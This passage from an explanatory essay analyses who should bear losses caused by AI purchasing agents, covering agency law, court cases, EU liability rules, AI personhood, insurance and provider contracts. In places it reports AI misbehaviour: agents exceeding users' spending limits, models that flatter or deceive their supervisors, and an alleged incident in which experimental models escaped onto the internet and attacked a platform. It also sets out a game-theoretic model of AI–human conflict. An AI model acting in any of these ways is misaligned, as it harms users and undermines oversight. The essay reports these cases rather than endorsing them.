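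That price came from another trader, B2C2, whose software based its offers on those already in the market. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the program would keep running if there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at or just under the fallback price, and the exchange charged the two customers about 3,092 bitcoin, more than they had, for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

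The judges held, by four votes to one, that the trades were binding. Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, which required B2C2 to have known that the customers were mistaken about a term. Because software cannot have knowledge, the majority considered what its programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Boonen had realized that the market might run out of offers, but he had not seriously expected anyone to trade at his fallback price and had not chosen it to exploit somebody's error. The two customers' wrong assumption that the exchange would work properly was not a mistake about the terms of the trades. All the software involved in making the trades had run as programmed. The majority added that the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms without bargaining for a chance to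 review the results.

Jonathan Mance dissented, calling computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The answer was easy to find because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He thought the law should also be able to undo the trades if a mouse had eaten through the cable that carried the prices, even though nobody would be at fault. That example is closer to the warehouse fire than the real facts were, because Quoine could have prevented the real breakdown by updating one program.

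The ruling helps the case against principals, but less than it first seems to. It holds people to the agreements their software makes with outsiders, even in conditions nobody planned for. But Quoine, the company that ran the faulty system, ended up owing B2C2 the proceeds, and the court did not decide how Quoine and its two customers should divide the loss. The result fits the superior risk bearer theory well, since Quoine could have prevented the loss most cheaply, though the majority did not reason in those terms.

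The majority's method also depends on the software always giving the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when the output can vary. A language model's developers never wrote down a fallback price, and the importer that instructed the model may not know what the model will offer.

### An airline's chatbot

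*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) appears to be another case of a principal being held liable for its software. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how Air Canada's chatbot told customers that they could claim a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, although the airline's terms allowed no such refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from it and responsible for its own mistakes. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

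Air Canada was both the principal, because the chatbot answered customers on its behalf, and the deployer, because it offered the chatbot to the public on its own website. In the importer's case, two firms hold these roles separately. The customer who relied on the chatbot was an outsider, like the seller of substitute goods in the importer's case. The decision therefore supports holding a business responsible to outsiders for its software, but it gives no reason to favor a provider over its own customer. Air Canada could also have prevented the wrong answer by checking the chatbot against its terms, whereas neither firm in the importer's case could have prevented the fire.

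### Where the argument weakens

Attribution rules mainly protect people who deal with a principal. A seller can't see whose model the importer uses, how it is configured or what the provider has promised, so the seller needs one identifiable party to pay. That reason no longer applies once the seller has been paid and the importer seeks compensation from the provider. UNCITRAL's guide states explicitly that the model law does not affect a user's claims against the company that supplies the system. A rule can therefore make the importer, as principal, pay the seller and still let the importer recover the money from the provider.

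Indemnity is part of the relationship between principal and agent, but it is one side of an exchange. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty and both sides must consent. A human buyer who ignores instructions can lose his commission and be sued, so it is safer for the importer to promise to cover his honest losses. An AI agent cannot consent or pay damages, and Gabison and Xian conclude that current AI agents cannot form a genuine agency relationship. To claim the indemnity, the provider would have to show that it was itself the importer's agent. It would then owe the importer an agent's duties, which it could not fairly refuse while claiming an agent's protection.

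The section's fairness clause doesn't fill this gap. Under it, a jury must put the loss on the principal if the principal should fairly bear it, which assumes an answer to the question the importer and the provider are arguing about.

The principal's knowledge is limited too, since an importer who knows its own business may know very little about how its AI agent will behave after a fire. Gabison and Xian argue that users may not be best placed to spot a defect in an AI agent, and may be unable to change how it works even if they do. They see this as a reason to apply product liability to AI failures, which would place the cost on the provider. Supervising the agent may not help much, because some models flatter or deceive the people who supervise them. Gilbert + Tobin cite a study in which buying agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget for a phone about 10 percent of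 the time, and nearly 20 percent when the budget was in the middle of the range. Newer agents may do better, but a buyer who set a clear limit had already taken the obvious precaution.

Consumers are in a weaker position than firms here. A company that places hundreds of orders can test an agent, compare providers and learn from its mistakes, while somebody booking one holiday can't. Stanford Law School's article raises the question of whether the risk that agents will ignore instructions is so well known that customers accept it just by using them. Consumers probably shouldn't be treated as accepting it, because a person can be vaguely aware that AI makes mistakes without knowing which mistakes to expect or how much they might cost.

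The same article suggests that UETA already protects customers by letting them reverse a purchase if their agent gave them no chance to correct an error. That reading is hard to reconcile with the drafters' comments, which limit the provision to a person who makes an error while dealing with the other party's software, such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website. If the buyer's own agent makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake generally applies, which is much less generous. In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have since drafted separate terms for businesses, which the institute has not yet approved.

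Some purchases are also hard to classify as the principal's choice. The American law firm FBT Gibbons calls a purchase "misauthorized" if a genuine agent stays within its settings but does something its user never expected, such as accepting a poor substitute. A consumer might tell the bank that the payment was unauthorized, and the bank might reply that the agent used valid credentials. FBT Gibbons considers the American payment rules unclear on this point. It also notes that the platform usually designs the settings, including whether the agent must ask before it uses a new seller or accepts a substitute. If the principal had no way to require approval for substitutes, it should not bear the loss on the ground that it chose not to require approval.

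These objections do little to help the importer with the loss from the fire itself. The importer is a business, it chose the supplier and the limit, and it would have faced the same prices if it had ordered by phone. If the agent worked properly and the provider never promised the goods, the importer should probably bear the extra cost. If the agent instead buys the substitute goods for $52,000 without asking, the seller could probably hold the importer to that purchase, because the seller had no way of knowing about the $40,000 limit. But the importer had forbidden the agent to spend that much, so it would have a good argument that the provider should cover any loss the purchase caused. That loss might be less than $12,000, because the importer would have the goods and might have chosen to buy them at that price anyway.

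## The case for placing the loss on the provider or on the AI itself

An importer can choose its supplier and set a spending limit, but it can't change how its AI agent responds when the supplier's warehouse burns down. The provider determined that response when it designed and tested the agent. Scholars of tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, have used this point to argue that the makers of AI agents should pay for the harm those agents cause. Applying this argument to a purchase that has become more expensive is an inference.

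### Faults that only the provider can fix

No provider could have stopped the fire, so the argument is strongest for the part of the loss that the agent's behavior adds. Suppose other sellers charged $46,000 for 500 units on the morning of the fire and $52,000 two days later, after the supplier's other customers had started looking for stock. If the agent had reported the fire at once, the importer could have bought the goods for $6,000 more than the original price. Instead, the agent spent two days resending the order to a supplier with no stock, which cost the importer another $6,000. The importer relied on the agent for news of the order and couldn't have shortened the delay, but the provider could have, by making the agent report any order that a supplier doesn't confirm within an hour.

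Suppose also that this fault affects one order in 2,000. An importer that orders once a year would expect to encounter it once in 2,000 years, and would probably blame the fire. A provider that handles 10,000 orders a year would see about five cases, costing its customers $30,000 in total, and could notice what they had in common. If the repair costs $20,000 in engineers' time, it pays for itself within a year. No single customer would spend $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $3 an order, and customers can't change the agent's code. Gabison and Xian recommend building mechanisms into agents that detect misconduct and fail safely, which whoever builds the agent would also have to do.

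A provider that pays for such losses saves $30,000 a year by making the repair, even if no customer ever hears about the fault. If it didn't pay for them, it might still make the repair to attract customers, but hardly any customers could notice a $3 difference in expected losses between two rival agents.

Under Posner and Rosenfield's test, the provider would therefore bear the second $6,000. The first $6,000 is harder to place on the provider. Unless the provider skipped an easy check for a backup supplier, the only argument for doing so is that it can spread losses through its fees.

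### Developers and deployers

The provider is often two companies. A developer trains the model, and a deployer builds a purchasing service around it and sells the service to importers. The developer can test how the model reacts when a supplier fails, and can correct a model that exceeds a limit such as "at most $40,000". The deployer decides which sellers the agent can search, how long it waits for a confirmation, when it must ask for approval and what it records. If the deployer never gave the agent a way to receive notices from suppliers, even an excellent model would not have learned about the fire.

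If only one of the two companies had to pay, the other would have less reason to fix its own part. They can use their contract with each other to pass the cost to whichever of them caused the problem, so it seems sensible to let the importer claim from either one and leave them to divide the bill. The importer would not have to find out whose software failed, and could still claim from the other company if the deployer were a small company that had run out of money.

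### A rule that depends on what the user knew

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) asks which liability rule would give everyone involved the right incentives. He uses three examples: a doctor who relies on an AI agent to read scans, a driver whose semi-autonomous car hits a cyclist, and a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. He calls all three people "deployers", a broader use of the word that would include the importer. The importer most resembles the client, who chose the tool and suffers the harm himself.

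If the law does nothing, losses stay where they fall, which Herbosch points out is also a policy choice. This has an advantage when the loss falls on the client, who then has a reason to check the tool's work when a mistake would be expensive. If clients knew exactly how reliable each tool was, they would buy the better ones, and developers would need no further incentive to improve them. But developers can't fully predict how their own agents will behave, so they can't give clients that knowledge. Herbosch therefore favors strict liability, under which developers pay even if they were not careless, and he thinks the case for it grows with the complexity of the agent. The case is stronger still for the patient and the cyclist, who may not even know that an AI system is involved.

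In his view, the developer's share should fall as the user's choice becomes freer and better informed. This gives developers a reason to explain what their agents can't do and to build agents whose decisions people can check. A well-warned user with relevant expertise might bear nearly all of the loss. In the importer's case, a clear notice that the agent does not follow news about suppliers would shift much of the loss to an experienced buyer. A general notice that AI makes mistakes should shift very little, since it doesn't help the buyer decide what to check.

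Herbosch argues that a provider should not escape liability just because its agent is faster and more accurate than a human buyer, since the agent may still have faults that its developer could cheaply repair.

American law does not follow his rule. Products liability, the law on defective goods, is strict only for manufacturing defects. Courts judge a product's design by whether it was reasonable, and Herbosch expects them to treat most of an agent's mistakes as design problems. He suggests classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect instead. A developer whose agent was never trained to handle a failed supplier might then have to pay without any proof of carelessness. But products liability does not cover purely economic losses, which Herbosch considers a shortcoming, and negligence law sometimes limits recovery for them too. As long as the products liability exclusion stands,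 the importer's best claim is probably in contract.

Some critics doubt that tort law can cope with AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes a chatbot that drafts an email, leaving a person to decide what to do with it, from agents that run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages for their users. The paper predicts that courts will struggle with the long, branching and partly hidden chains of causes these agents create. Herbosch thinks such worries are overstated. A claimant has to show only that the agent more likely than not caused the harm, and that harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Courts already face uncertain causes in medical cases, where they sometimes compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. He also wants companies to keep logs, since a company without them will find it hard to show that it was careful. In the importer's case, a log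 would probably settle the main dispute, because it would show when the agent first had reason to think something was wrong.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would welcome new laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI, but they think such rules will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. This is a serious concern for a powerful AI that its maker cannot control. It matters much less for a purchasing agent, as long as the provider collects the fees and can switch the agent off.

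### Europe's new product liability rules

For personal injuries, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes closer to what Herbosch wants. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from December 9.

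A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging defectiveness must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product goes on sale, unless the defect comes from software updates under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as a manufacturer. That could include a deployer that retrains a developer's model.

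The directive also addresses hidden causes. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption.

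None of this would help the importer recover its lost profit. Only natural persons can claim, and the importer is probably a company. Even a sole trader could claim only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for them. A claimant can also recover financial losses that result from these kinds of damage, so a self-employed driver injured by a defective car could presumably claim lost earnings. But the importer's lost profit results from a higher price, not from any of these kinds of damage. The agent was also not defective if it did nothing unsafe.

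The directive does not affect claims under a contract. A manufacturer cannot use its contract terms to escape liability to an injured person under the directive, but that protection does not cover a business's ordinary commercial losses.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is trying to hold an AI provider responsible for harm that the state considers foreseeable. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the case concerns a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested the technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that it misled consumers. Bonta called the attack one of "80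 known incidents". He considered it "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address such behavior. He added that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If he is right about the other labs, it is harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless, but his point also supports the argument that it could have foreseen the attack.

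The allegations fit the prevention argument well. OpenAI built the models and ran the tests, so it was much better placed than Hugging Face to keep the models off the internet. But the suit is about injury to outsiders, who had no chance to negotiate how OpenAI ran its tests. The importer had a contract with its provider and could have asked for a guarantee, or chosen a provider that offered one. Even a complete victory for California would therefore give little guidance on who should bear the loss on a failed bargain.

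### Effects on prices, care and caution

The objection that higher fees would make careful importers pay for careless ones is strong when an unreliable supplier causes the loss. It is much weaker for a fault like the two-day delay, which affects careful and careless importers equally. Spread over 10,000 orders, the $20,000 repair adds $2 to each fee in the first year and removes an expected loss of $3. Importers therefore save an average of $1 per order that year, and more once they have paid for the repair. But a flat $2 charge would leave someone who places $400 orders worse off, so the provider should base the charge on order size.

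Herbosch proposes comparative negligence to deal with users who take less care because they expect compensation. This rule reduces a claimant's compensation according to the claimant's share of the fault. Suppose the agent reported the fire one day late, the importer then ignored the message for another day, and each day added $3,000 to the price. The provider would pay for the first day and the importer for the second, so the importer would still have a reason to read its messages.

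This works for carelessness that leaves a record. A court would find it much harder to judge whether the importer should have kept more spare stock or promised fewer units to its customers. The provider could partly solve this problem by leaving the first $1,000 of every loss with the importer, as many insurance policies do. The importer would then have more reason to take care than under full cover, but less than if it bore the whole loss.

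The user's carelessness should not always release the provider either. Herbosch mentions a case in which Tesla blamed the driver for an accident with a semi-autonomous car. He warns against encouraging developers to design systems that highlight users' negligence instead of reducing harm. A purchasing agent that sent forty alerts a day would highlight the importer's negligence, because the importer would nearly always have ignored one of them.

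Liability could also discourage companies from developing useful agents. Herbosch takes this concern seriously when many of the benefits go to people who don't pay for them, such as pedestrians protected by safer cars. He suggests that society bear part of the cost in those cases, through subsidies or mandatory insurance. The argument is weaker for a purchasing agent, because most of the benefits go to the customer, who can pay for them.

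A provider that pays for bad purchases but not for missed ones may make its agent stop or ask for approval too often. But customers will notice unnecessary questions every day and can move to a provider whose agent asks fewer. Competition should therefore limit excessive caution better than it limits a fault that affects one order in 2,000.

### Making the AI agent pay

Some scholars would make the agent itself liable by giving it legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Corporations already have this capacity, and Alicia Lai proposed in 2021 to use them as a model for AI systems. The idea has some appeal as a way to prevent losses, since the agent is in the best position to look for another seller when circumstances change.

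Herbosch opposes such proposals because lawmakers would have to define what an agent can legally do, give it an estate and arrange for humans to represent it. He also argued in 2025 that AI agents were not yet independent enough to justify the effort. That objection will weaken as agents need less human help, but someone will still have to fund the estate.

One answer is a dedicated fund for each agent. If the provider has to refill the fund after every loss, the provider bears the loss. If the provider pays in only once, the law has capped its liability. If part of each importer's fee goes into the fund, importers are paying for their own protection. Giving the AI legal personality doesn't remove the need to choose among these arrangements.

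A small fund also weakens the incentive to be careful. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1986 article by the economist Steven Shavell on what he called the judgment-proof problem. A party that can't pay for all the harm it causes has no financial reason to consider the part it can't pay. An agent with $1,000 that faces a $12,000 loss will disregard $11,000 of it. In the earlier example, checking for a backup supplier cut the chance of a loss by 0.4 percentage points. That check was worth $48 an order, but it would save this agent only $4, so the agent will skip it if it costs $10.

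The agent may also take bad gambles. Suppose it can keep any money it saves, and an unreliable seller offers the goods for $100 less but with an extra 2 percent chance of a $12,000 loss. The deal saves $100 but adds an expected loss of $240. Because the agent can lose no more than $1,000, its own expected loss is only $20, so it will take the deal.

Splitting the same money among many agents makes the problem worse. If 10,000 agents each handle one order and hold $1,000, they have $10 million altogether. If 50 of the orders go wrong, the importers lose $600,000, but the 50 agents responsible can pay only $50,000. A single company with the $10 million could pay in full. A provider might therefore welcome legal personality for its agents as a way to limit its own liability.

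These calculations also assume that the agent wants to keep its money. An agent that has no use for money will ignore the whole $12,000. And if thousands of copies of one model are working, taking money from one copy may not change how the others behave. The developer could retrain them all, but it has little reason to do so if it doesn't bear the loss.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving human-level AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which would give the AIs something to lose. They think this would reduce the risk of a catastrophic conflict with humans. In their model, humans and AIs each get 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

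Enforceable contracts let the two sides trade. Each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but they can repeat it. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

Giving AIs rights would also make penalties more useful. A company can now shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals it dislikes, so Salib and Goldstein think the threat of further punishment would add little deterrence. An AI that owned property and could earn more would have something to lose from breaking the rules, and courts could match the penalty to the violation.

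Salib and Goldstein did not design their proposal to allocate commercial losses, so applying it to the importer is an inference. An agent that had earned plenty of money, and wanted to keep it, could promise 500 units for $40,000 and pay damages like any other solvent seller, but a new agent with only $1,000 could not. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit. They compare today's AIs, which sometimes agree to foolish bargains, to children, who can cancel their contracts in most American states. If the law gave inexperienced AIs the same protection, an agent could cancel its promise after the fire and leave the importer with the full $12,000 loss.

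## Whether losses from AI agents can be priced and insured

The earlier comparison between the importer and the provider used invented figures for the cost of bearing risk. The provider was the superior risk bearer as long as carrying the risk of an order cost it less than $31. Whether a real provider could carry the risk for less than that depends largely on how often its customers' losses occur together.

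### How far pooling helps

Once the agent has checked for a backup supplier, an order in that illustration carries a 0.1 percent chance of a $12,000 loss, for an expected loss of $12. The standard deviation, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average, is $12,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about $379. Let s be this deviation, n the number of orders, and k the correlation between the losses on any two of them. The standard deviation of the average loss per order is then:

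s × √(k + (1 − k)/n)

The variance (the squared deviation) of the total loss is s² for each of the n orders plus ks² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the formula. As n grows, (1 − k)/n shrinks toward zero, but k doesn't change. For losses this rare, k is roughly the chance that a second order fails if the first has.

The correlation, k, depends on what causes the losses. Fires in separate warehouses are independent, so k is zero. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the agent has a hidden fault in how it handles failed suppliers, and that the fault would make 0.2 percent of orders fail. The expected loss is still $12, but k is about 0.001, because one failure is evidence that the fault exists. Or suppose that nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year a faulty update ruins a tenth of all orders. The expected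 loss is again $12, but k is about 0.1.

| Cause of the losses | Correlation | Deviation per order, 100 orders | 10,000 orders | 1,000,000 orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate fires | 0 | $38 | $4 | $0.38 |
| Hidden fault | 0.001 | $40 | $13 | $12 |
| Faulty update | 0.1 | $125 | $120 | $120 |

A provider with 10,000 orders a year could prepare for the fires or the hidden fault by holding three standard deviations of its yearly losses in reserve. If holding money costs it 5 percent a year, the reserve would cost less than $2 an order. The faulty update would cost $12 million in the year it happened, a hundred times the average yearly loss. Holding that much in reserve would cost $60 an order, nearly twice the $31 at which the importer becomes the better risk bearer.

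Only the provider can test an update before release, so it is best placed to prevent the losses an update causes, even though these are the losses it is least able to pool. The correlation doesn't affect an uninsured importer, which loses $12,000 whether or not a thousand others do too. Leaving the loss with the importers spreads the $12 million over a thousand firms. That may be cheaper if each can absorb its share, but not if many of them would fail. If the importers all buy cover from the same insurer, that insurer bears the $12 million instead.

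### Why users of one model can fail together

Users of one model depend on the same trained network and often get updates at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three developers account for over 80 percent of deployments. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if the market for AI insurance grows, though the coauthors include academics and staff of large insurers.

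Some failures can affect many users or firms at once. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had started to reinforce users' delusions. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on one Salesforce product. A single court ruling that expands liability could raise the expected losses of thousands of firms at once.

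However, identical agents do not always produce highly correlated losses. If every copy of a purchasing agent mishandles warehouse fires in the same way, each copy still causes a loss only when there is a fire. The correlation is high only when the agents share the trigger as well as the fault, as with a bad update, an outage, or a malicious message that circulates among them. Developers can also repair every copy at once. Trout and colleagues think the correlated risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly as businesses depend on a few models for more important work.

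Most companies that build on these models keep a second developer's model as a backup. This helps with outages, but it protects less against errors if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In test results from Hugging Face, they did so 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. In results from HELM, another collection of model tests, the figure was 60 percent. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97 percent of their shared errors. More accurate models tended to agree more often when wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

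This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes it. The study sampled five answers from each model to each of a set of difficult science questions, so any two models had 25 pairings of answers per question. It then divided the number of pairings in which both models gave the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one was wrong. For example, if one model gives a certain wrong answer twice, the other gives it three times, and all their other answers are right, the result is 6 out of 19. The study compares this result with the agreement expected from the question itself, since nearly every model gives the same wrong answer to some questions. An insurer would have no reason to make that correction, because a situation that every model gets wrong costs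 it the same whatever the reason.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that all four models it tested got the same 172 yes-or-no questions about writing systems wrong. The test had at most 3,000 questions, covering ten features of each of 300 scripts. If each model had independently missed a fifth of them, all four would have missed only about five of the same questions. Writing systems have little to do with purchasing, but a supplier's collapse may also be rare in models' training data.

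None of these studies gives a value for k, because they score answers to test questions and an insurer needs data on monetary losses. But they give reason to doubt that using several models would do much to spread the risk. Suppose a deployer divides its 10,000 orders equally among three models, and losses on orders handled by the same model have a correlation of 0.1. The deviation per order falls from $120 to $69 if losses under different models are independent, but only to $98 if they have a correlation of 0.05.

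### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and many covered its risks without charging for them. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent coverage" still accounted for over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

Insurers have started to exclude losses from generative AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms, introduced exclusions in January 2026 that insurers can add to commercial general liability policies. These policies mainly pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. According to *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a guide to one of the forms by the law firm Cohen Seglias, the form's definition covers any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. That would probably include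 a purchasing agent that writes an order. Trout and colleagues name W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance among the insurers that have filed their own exclusions, and report that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms.

Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes broader, "absolute" exclusions that remove cover whenever the use or development of AI is involved. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November 2026 exclusions were also spreading through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Lucas added that most policyholders had not checked whether they were affected.

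These exclusions make little difference to the importer's own $12,000 loss, because liability insurance pays for harm to others and the importer has only paid more for its goods. They matter more to a provider that promised the goods, because it would most likely look to its errors and omissions policy for cover if the importer sued. Cyber insurance may not fill the gap, because an agent that uses the importer's own password to buy the wrong goods hasn't hacked anyone. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack.

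A small market for dedicated cover has begun to develop. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, aimed at cases that standard cyber and general liability policies do not cover (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). In September, CFC had added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, following a similar move by Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to combine prevention and insurance by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking bad actions before they happen, and putting its own money behind the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*).

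Trout and colleagues describe the dedicated policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. They cover failures such as invented information, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. A $50 million limit would be plenty for one importer and enough for the faulty update in the earlier example, but far less than the largest companies would need.

The policies also tend to leave out correlated risk. Insurers currently control it by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they continue to do so for now. A deployer whose purchasing service fails because of a defect in its developer's model may therefore have no cover for a failure that would affect all its customers at once.

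### Putting a price on an agent

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium. An insurer multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability and by the amount of use, adjusts the result for the system's safeguards and for the industry, and multiplies it by a loading for correlated losses. It then divides by one minus its profit margin. For a deployer with 10,000 orders, the expected loss is $120,000. If good safeguards reduce this by 20 percent, the industry adjustment raises the result by 20 percent, the loading is 1.5 and the profit margin is 10 percent, the premium is $192,000, or $19.20 an order.

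The loading is the hardest part to estimate. In the faulty update example, an insurer with no other business would need a loading of about 6 just to recover the $60 cost of its reserves, which would raise the premium to $76.80 an order. A large insurer could use the same reserves to back policies on hurricanes and car accidents, so its loading could be much lower. This is one reason an insurer might bear the risk more cheaply than the provider or the importer.

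Insurers usually estimate probabilities from past claims, but past claims go out of date quickly when the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. Trout and colleagues would rely more on tests. Running an agent through thousands of realistic orders would show how often it fails, and deliberate attempts to make it fail would show how bad the damage could get. They would also replace cruder measures, such as a company's revenue, with records of use.

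Nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated the risk of accidents well despite having very little data, with help from engineers and frequent inspections. But reactors change slowly, whereas an AI agent that passed its tests in January may run on a different model in March.

Methods from cyber insurance may not transfer well either. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for good security, but Erin Kenneally argues that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Hinton (2026), who interviewed Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, notes that her company aims to supply insurers with better evidence. Kenneally therefore has an incentive to find the existing evidence inadequate.

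### What the providers' contracts do

OpenAI and Anthropic leave most of these losses with their customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, updated November 13) make users responsible for supervising agents and for what the agents do, including "transactions made on your behalf." Users must also monitor their accounts and report any errors to the bank or payment company.

In the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses, OpenAI promised that the service would broadly match its documentation, and otherwise supplied it "as is". It excluded liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and limited its total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. These limits had exceptions, including one for gross negligence.

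Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exclude "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services", which is close to the importer's loss, along with lost profits and other indirect losses. They limit any remaining liability to the last twelve months' fees, so an importer that had paid $1,200 in that period could recover at most $1,200. These limits protect the customer as well as Anthropic, and they apply to negligence claims as far as the law allows.

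Consumers get even less. In Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users accept responsibility for all actions the service takes for them and acknowledge that these may not "be error free or operate as you intended". Anthropic disclaims all liability for damages where the law permits. It also caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the last six months' payments, so somebody who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. Users also agree to indemnify Anthropic for losses that arise from their use of the service. Product liability law can override such terms for personal injuries, but that doesn't help a user whose agent makes a bad purchase.

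Both companies do accept one large risk. They promise to defend business customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property and to pay the resulting damages. The usual limits on liability do not apply to this promise, but it has exceptions, for example if the customer altered the output or knew that it infringed.

An importer may not sign any of these contracts, because it buys from a deployer that has built a service on one of the models. If the deployer promised 500 units for $40,000, it would owe the importer the extra $12,000. The developer's terms would stop the deployer from recovering most of that money, and the deployer's insurance might exclude failures of the developer's model. The deployer therefore has a strong reason to write similar limits into its own terms.

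### Lower cost or stronger bargaining power

If Posner and Rosenfield are right that bargaining power affects a contract's price but not who takes each risk, the providers' terms are evidence that their customers are the better risk bearers.

The argument depends on customers noticing the terms and being willing to pay for better ones. If a provider covered bad purchases and added $20 to its fee, customers might notice only the higher fee. The coverage would also attract the importers with the least reliable suppliers. The same terms apply to a customer who drafts emails and one who places $40,000 orders, so the provider would find it hard to price the protection fairly without a separate contract for purchases. For any of these reasons, the provider might refuse a risk that it could bear more cheaply than the customer could.

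The intellectual property indemnity is some evidence against a pure bargaining-power explanation, since the same companies took on a serious risk for the same customers. It also fits the superior risk bearer theory fairly well, because the developers chose the training data and can defend one lawsuit on behalf of all customers, while customers remain responsible for changes they make themselves. One ruling about training data could affect every customer, so this risk is correlated too, and correlation alone can't explain why the developers refuse to cover bad purchases. But the developers may offer the indemnity because large customers insisted on it, which would instead be evidence of those customers' bargaining power.

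Insurers' behavior is better evidence about costs. Their business is accepting risks for a price, so their refusal to cover failures of the underlying model suggests that correlated failures are expensive to bear. It doesn't show that customers bear them more cheaply than developers, because customers can't easily buy the cover either. Cost is a much weaker excuse for refusing to bear independent losses, such as those from warehouse fires. If a provider could carry these losses for $2 an order but refused to do so at any price, that would suggest that something other than cost explains its terms.

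Negotiated contracts would provide a better test than standard terms, which are as inconclusive as the silence in Benoliel's contracts. If large customers pay extra for a higher limit on liability, the extra fee is an upper bound on what the risk costs the provider, assuming the provider isn't selling the protection at a loss. If they get the higher limit at no extra charge, bargaining power is the more likely explanation.

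### Who holds the evidence

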